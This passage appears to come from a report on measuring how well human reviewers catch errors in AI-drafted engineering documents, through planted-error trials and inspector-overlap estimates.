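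A team can make its own trial more realistic by planting complete errors, each with a matching rationale and test, and by deleting some requirements. It can also reuse errors from earlier AI drafts. Those that reviewers caught will probably be too easy, and those that surfaced only on the test rig may be too hard, so using both gives a range of difficulty. The team could also follow *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which put no more than four errors in each altered copy, because a text full of mistakes is unlike a normal one, and included clean copies to count false alarms.

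The overlap method that Bloomfield tried on defeaters needs no planted errors. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014), the method needs at least four inspectors to give suitable results, which is a lot for most engineering documents. It also underestimates the number of errors if every inspector misses the same fluent ones.

Reviewers should know that documents may contain planted errors, partly because this can keep them alert. Radar operators used to receive artificial targets on their screens for that reason. People may read more carefully during an announced trial, so a few errors spread over months of normal work would give a fairer measure of how well they usually review. Someone outside the review has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one afterwards. A program should then compare the document with the original, because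 a planted 12 bar left in the text would be a real error in the controller's specification.
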